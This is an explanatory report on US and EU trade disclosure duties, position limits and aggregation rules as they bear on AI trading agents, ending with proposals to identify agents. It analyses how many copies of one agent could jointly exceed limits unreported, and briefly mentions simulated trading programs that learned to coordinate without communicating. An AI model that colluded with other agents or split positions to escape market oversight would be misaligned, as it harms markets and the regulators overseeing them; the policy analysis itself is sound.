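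These were the main US duties in late 2026:

| Report | Who must be reported | Who sees it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-trader registration | Anyone who trades $20 million or two million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month | The SEC and the trader's brokers | Normally within ten days |
| Form 13F | Investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares | Everyone | 45 days after each quarter |
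| Schedule 13D | Anyone with more than 5% of a public company's voting shares | Everyone | Five business days |
| Schedule 13G, a shorter version of 13D | Holders above 5% who don't seek control | Everyone | Five business days, or 45 days after the quarter for many institutions |
| Futures large-trader report | Accounts above a set size, such as 350 crude oil contracts | The CFTC | Daily |
| Form PF | SEC-registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds | Financial regulators | Yearly, or quarterly for the largest hedge fund advisers |

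An agent that trades often would probably reach the large-trader threshold first, because that threshold depends on turnover and counts both purchases and sales. An agent that bought and sold its whole account every trading day would trade $200 million a month with about $4.8 million in the account. The SEC gives each large trader an identification number, which brokers attach to the trader's orders so investigators can follow them across brokers.

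Form 13F is more useful to rivals because it is public. Managers must file it every quarter once their holdings reach $100 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025). The form lists shares and some options held on the last day of the quarter, but not short sales or futures. A share bought on 2 January may not appear until the middle of May, and it never appears if the manager sells it on 30 March.

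The 13F duty applies to companies that invest their own money and to anyone who manages other people's money, but not to individuals who invest for themselves. Someone with $5 billion in a personal account could let an agent trade it without ever filing a 13F, but if they put the money into a company, the company would have to file.

Futures brokers must tell the CFTC who owns each large account and who controls its trading. The public sees only weekly totals for groups of traders.

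Form PF is a confidential report on hedge funds and other private funds, so it wouldn't apply to someone whose agent trades only that person's money. In April 2026, the SEC and CFTC proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion (Croke Fairchild, *SEC and CFTC Propose Raising the Filing Threshold to $1 Billion*, 2026). The proposal would also raise the threshold for more detailed hedge fund reports from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, according to the SEC. The regulators have also postponed a 2024 revision of the form until July 2027 (SEC, *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers*, 2026).

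The US has largely given up its register of company owners. A law that took effect in 2024 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted US companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. It also said it would delete what US owners had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered in a US state must still report, and they can leave out any US owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*). Brokers must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts. But if one person's agents trade through ten companies at ten brokers, investigators can no longer look up the common owner in a single register.

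### How position limits work

A standard US crude oil futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell 1,000 barrels for delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma, in a particular month. Nearly all traders close their contracts before delivery. Suppose one trader instead keeps contracts to buy 50 million barrels when only 54 million are available at Cushing. In what traders call a squeeze, sellers who don't own any oil must then find some or buy back their contracts, at almost any price the trader demands.

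To prevent squeezes, the CFTC limits holdings in the spot month, the last few days before a contract expires. It sets the limit at or below a quarter of the deliverable supply, which is the amount that sellers could realistically deliver. A table in the CFTC's public comment file puts the deliverable supply of crude oil at 53,775 contracts, a quarter of which is 13,444. FindLaw's *Speculative Position Limit Levels* gives a much lower actual limit, which starts at 6,000 contracts and falls to 5,000 and then 4,000 just before the last trading day.

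The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* sets federal spot-month limits on 25 physical commodity contracts, including oil, natural gas, gold, wheat and cattle. Nine of the farm contracts also have federal limits in other months, generally 10% of the first 50,000 contracts outstanding and 2.5% of the rest.

Outside the spot month, oil and metals exchanges can use accountability levels instead of fixed limits. A trader above the level must explain its position if the exchange asks, and must stop adding to it or reduce it if told to. For crude oil, the levels have been 10,000 contracts in any one month and 20,000 across all months combined.

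Exchanges also limit positions in financial contracts that the federal limits don't cover. For contracts expiring in September 2026, CME Group (2026) allowed each trader up to 2,000 bitcoin contracts, which cover 10,000 bitcoin, and 150,000 contracts on one kind of ten-year Treasury note. These limits apply during the day as well as at the close, so an agent that exceeds one at noon has broken it even if it sells everything by evening. In September 2025, another exchange, ICE, fined a trading firm $20,000 for exceeding its permitted position during the day and took back its $6,729 profit, according to *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

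According to the same presentation, breaking a position limit is a strict liability offence, so an agent's owner could not use ignorance of the breach as a defence, as they might with insider trading.

Companies can exceed the limits to hedge a business risk, as an oil producer does when it sells futures to protect against a fall in price. An agent that trades on its own forecasts can't use this exemption.

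### Options, event contracts and shares

US options exchanges set position limits according to how actively the underlying shares trade. For most companies, the limits range from 25,000 to 250,000 contracts on the same side of the market, meaning all positions that gain if the share rises, or all that gain if it falls. Each contract covers 100 shares, so even the lowest limit allows contracts on $125 million of stock at $50 a share. Brokers must report positions starting at 200 contracts. An agent could buy that many for $10,000 if each option cost 50 cents a share.

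Event contracts have looser limits. In early 2023, Kalshi allowed each member a position of up to $25,000 in any contract, according to its *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023). It replaced these limits with accountability levels in November 2024. Kalshi argues in *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) that this lets it monitor large positions without a fixed limit distorting prices. Market makers get higher levels because they must keep offering to trade.

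Kalshi measures a position by the most the trader can lose on it. A trader with a $25,000 limit could therefore buy 500,000 contracts at five cents each and gain $475,000 if the event happened. Such a limit does little to restrict someone who knows that an unlikely event is about to happen.

There is no general cap on shareholdings, so a trader can buy an entire company if its owners will sell. However, large purchases may need approval from competition authorities, and banks, airlines and broadcasters have their own ownership rules. A holder with more than 10% of a public company must report most trades in its shares within two business days and give up any profit from buying and selling them within a six-month period.

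### How the EU's commodity limits compare

Since 2022, EU position limits have covered derivatives on farm products and other commodity derivatives that regulators consider critical or significant. Contracts in the second group must average at least 300,000 lots outstanding. To set a limit, national regulators normally start from 25% of deliverable supply for the spot month and 25% of outstanding contracts for other months, then adjust for each market.

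For a farm contract with one million lots outstanding, the EU's starting point for the position limit outside the spot month would be 250,000 lots, compared with 28,750 under the US formula. But outside the spot month the EU also limits positions in its largest energy contracts, while US oil and gas traders face no federal limit.

The UK has gone further than the EU in letting trading venues set position limits. Tunstead (2026) reports in *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* that the German energy company RWE wants the EU to do the same. Venues know their markets well, but they earn fees from the large traders they would restrict.

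### An agent with $10,000, $50 million or $5 billion

Suppose an agent puts all its money into shares, oil futures or one event contract, without borrowing. Suppose also that shares cost $50 each and oil costs $80 a barrel, so a standard 1,000-barrel oil contract is worth $80,000.

| Agent's money | First rule in shares | First rule in oil futures | First rule in event contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
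| $10,000 | None | None | None |
| $50 million | Large-trader registration | Daily report to the CFTC | Kalshi's accountability level |
| $5 billion | The same, then 13F and 5% reports | The same, then the spot-month limit | The same, but the market is too small |

With $10,000, the agent can buy 200 shares or one "micro" oil contract for 100 barrels. It faces only the checks that apply to every account.

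With $50 million, the agent can buy a million shares at $50 each. If it does so in one day, its owner must register as a large trader. If it buys more than 5% of a company, which it can do in any company worth less than $1 billion, the owner must also report the holding publicly. In oil, the agent can hold 625 contracts without borrowing, which is enough to require daily reports but only about a tenth of the spot-month limit. However, futures traders put up only part of a contract's value as collateral. If the collateral is 10%, the same $50 million supports 6,250 contracts, which exceeds the limit.

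With $5 billion in oil futures, the agent would hold 62,500 contracts, more than the estimated deliverable supply. It would have to cut these to 6,000 before the spot month, leaving less than a tenth of its money in the contract. It could hold the full $5 billion in shares, but if its owner were a company, that company would have to publish the holdings every quarter.

In event contracts, the agent would run out of people to bet against long before it had bet its $5 billion, which is more than all the money traded in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market.

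### Would a thousand copies count as one trader?

Traders could otherwise avoid position limits by splitting a position among several accounts, so the federal rules in eCFR's *Limits on Positions* require each person to add together all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%. People who act under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding" count as one trader.

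Somebody who owns a thousand agents therefore has one limit for all of them, however many companies hold the accounts. How the limit applies is less clear if a thousand strangers each own one copy of the same agent. Suppose each copy buys 20 crude oil contracts and keeps them into the spot month. Together they hold 20,000 contracts, more than three times the limit and over a third of the deliverable supply, but each account is far below the 350 contracts at which daily reports begin.

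These accounts have no common owner, so the next question is who controls the trading. The same model makes every decision, but the rule refers to control by a "person", and the model is not a person. Each customer controls their own agent's trading if they write its instructions and can stop it, and the developer only sells access to a general model.

The case for combining the accounts is much stronger if a company sells a finished trading agent and chooses its strategy, while customers only deposit money. A human manager with power of attorney over a thousand accounts would have to combine them. The rule covers control "by power of attorney or otherwise", which is broad enough to include a company that controls accounts through software.

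A model's developer might never choose a trade but still be able to change every copy's behaviour with an update. CFTC staff considered a similar problem with parent companies in *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017). They let a parent certify that it did not control a subsidiary's derivatives trading, without also certifying that it could not do so. By analogy, the power to update a model would not amount to control until the developer used it to direct trades, but a court might not accept that analogy.

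The owners do not have an agreement just because their agents behave alike. The rule concerns understandings between people or companies, so this holds even if the agents learned to coordinate without communicating, as programs did in the Wharton simulations. A regulator could more easily infer an agreement if the owners had all joined a service that promised to coordinate their trades.

Another clause covers accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", but it applies only to a person who holds or controls positions in more than one such account, and each owner here has just one. Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016) points out that the rules don't define the phrase. Since 2017, CFTC staff have said they will not recommend enforcing the clause unless a trader wilfully uses such accounts to evade the limits.

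In July 2025, CFTC staff extended this policy until the agency writes a new rule, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). Trade associations for hedge funds, futures firms and securities firms had asked for the extension. MFA, the hedge fund association, argued that ending the policy would add cost and complexity without improving oversight.

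Under the present wording, a thousand copies of an agent with unconnected owners would probably count as a thousand separate traders, unless one company directs them all. The 5% disclosure rule for shares has the same weakness. A thousand owners with 0.02% each together hold 20% of a company, but they have nothing to report unless they act as a group.

The futures rules treat shared software as a sign of common control in one situation. If one company owns 10% or more of another, the two can keep their position limits separate only if they use "separately developed and independent trading systems", among other conditions. Two such companies running the same trading agent would struggle to meet that condition.

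The CFTC could apply the same test to unrelated owners, but they would then have to share one limit. If a thousand owners split a limit of 6,000 contracts equally, each could hold six. No owner could see what the others held, and because intent is irrelevant, each could break the law through strangers' trades. Copies with different instructions might also bet in opposite directions.

Exchanges can deal with the problem better, because they can see trading across all the accounts and order traders to reduce their positions. But they would need to recognise that the accounts were making similar trades together, which is difficult if their records don't identify the model.

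A similar question arises when one trader holds many related event contracts. An agent might use one forecast to bet on the winner of an election, the margin of victory and the party that will control Congress. In *Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC asked for comments on possible new rules, including how to add up positions across similar contracts. The rule it proposed in June concerns the types of event contract that exchanges may list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

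### Whether the limits work

US law directs the CFTC to set position limits where they are needed to prevent the harms of excessive speculation, according to a 2026 notice from the agency. The law does not direct it to limit traders' wealth, and the details of the rules reflect this. In natural gas, for example, the spot-month limit is 2,000 contracts, but a trader who holds no contracts for physical delivery may hold up to 10,000 cash-settled ones on each exchange, because that trader can't squeeze sellers by demanding gas. A trader could also hold the maximum in all 25 federally limited contracts at once. Jane Street earned its record revenue while subject to US disclosure duties and position limits.

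The Hunt family of Texas tested the limits and the aggregation rule in 1977, when several family members together held more than 20 million bushels of soybean futures. The limit was three million per trader, and a federal appeals court treated them as one trader. Relatives are much easier to link than a thousand strangers who use the same software.

Two of the Hunt brothers and their partners bought well over 100 million ounces of silver and silver futures, and the price rose to about $50 an ounce in January 1980. The exchanges imposed position limits, demanded more collateral and restricted new purchases. By late March, the price had fallen to about $11. The episode shows that exchanges can undo a large position, but it is unclear how much the limits contributed because the other measures came at almost the same time.

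A trader can get around a limit on one exchange by using another. In August 2006, the New York Mercantile Exchange told the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its natural gas positions. Amaranth moved much of its trading to a less regulated electronic exchange and lost more than $6 billion the next month. Federal spot-month limits now cover linked natural gas contracts on other exchanges too. But the limit on cash-settled contracts applies separately on each exchange, so a trader can still hold more by using several.

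In September 2024, the CFTC fined one commodity firm $1.5 million for holding more than 2,000 contracts in a natural gas market and for poor supervision, according to FIA. Such cases show that regulators enforce position limits, but not how many squeezes the limits prevent. In 2012, a federal court struck down an earlier set of limits because the CFTC had not first determined that they were necessary.

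### How disclosure helps copycats

Public disclosure can reduce a trader's profit without prohibiting any trades, as in Gong and Liu's model, where traders must disclose every trade.

Real disclosure is much slower, but it still helps imitators. In *Copycat Funds* (2004), Frank, Poterba and colleagues compared expensive US mutual funds from the 1990s with imaginary funds that bought the same shares as soon as the originals had published their holdings. The originals did better before expenses, but the copies did about as well after expenses because they didn't have to pay for research.

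Form 13F disclosure would pose the greatest risk to an agent that holds shares for years. An agent that replaces its portfolio every day would reveal only about one portfolio in 63, and the information would be up to 45 days old when published.

Reports of large stakes reach the market sooner and can move prices immediately. In *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008), Brav, Jiang and colleagues found that a company's shares gained about 7% more than the market around the time an activist fund disclosed its stake. If an agent has bought 5% of a $2 billion company and wants another 5%, a 7% rise adds $7 million to both the value of its first stake and the cost of the second. The effect would probably be smaller for an agent with no plans to change the company, since activists' plans account for much of the rise.

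### Proposals to identify AI agents

Regulators could label orders from agents, register the agents or require reports on which models they use.

A label on each order would show how much trading comes from agents, and whether the agents were all selling during a crash. India already tags algorithmic orders, and EU investment firms must identify their own algorithms. The cost would be moderate for a broker such as Robinhood, which keeps agents in dedicated accounts. A broker without such accounts might be unable to tell whether a customer or the customer's agent had logged in. Regulators would also have to decide whether to label a trade that an agent suggested and a person approved.

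Only regulators should see the label that marks an order as coming from an agent. If other traders could see it, they could learn how agents respond to news and trade ahead of them.

Registration would tell regulators who was responsible for each agent before anything went wrong, but would take more work. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* reports a CFTC estimate that its position limit paperwork takes 776 respondents a total of 11,748 hours. If the owners of Robinhood's first 150,000 agent accounts each spent 15 minutes on a form, they would spend 37,500 hours in total. Each form would also go out of date whenever the owner changed the agent's instructions.

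Disclosing the model's name would do the most to solve the problem of a thousand copies, because regulators could see when apparently unrelated accounts were using the same system. The name is also much less sensitive than the source code that the CFTC once wanted trading firms to keep available. But many agents use several models, and developers replace them every few months. Two agents with the same model may also have completely different strategies, so regulators would need to compare their trades before drawing any conclusion.

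The SEC could add a question about AI to its large-trader form. This would take little extra work because those traders already file the form, but it would miss small accounts, even if a thousand of them used the same model. Brokers that connect customers to particular models could instead report the total bought and sold through each model. Regulators would then learn about herding without requiring anything from the customers.

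Such measures drew some political interest in 2026. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. Stevie Cline, an AI governance lawyer, proposed rewarding good conduct instead. American Banker's *CFTC requests public comment on prediction market rulemaking* (2026) reports that Cline asked the CFTC for a "safe harbor", or legal protection, in prediction markets for AI systems whose governance can be verified. The protection would encourage firms to keep better records, but firms that planned to ignore the rules would have little reason to apply.

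SEC Chairman Atkins opposes an entirely new set of rules for AI, and trade associations would probably object to the cost, as they did with the aggregation rule. New reporting requirements would also go against recent US policy, which has reduced what companies and funds must disclose. Even a strict reporting rule would miss agents that trade from their own blockchain wallets on decentralised exchanges, because no broker handles their orders.
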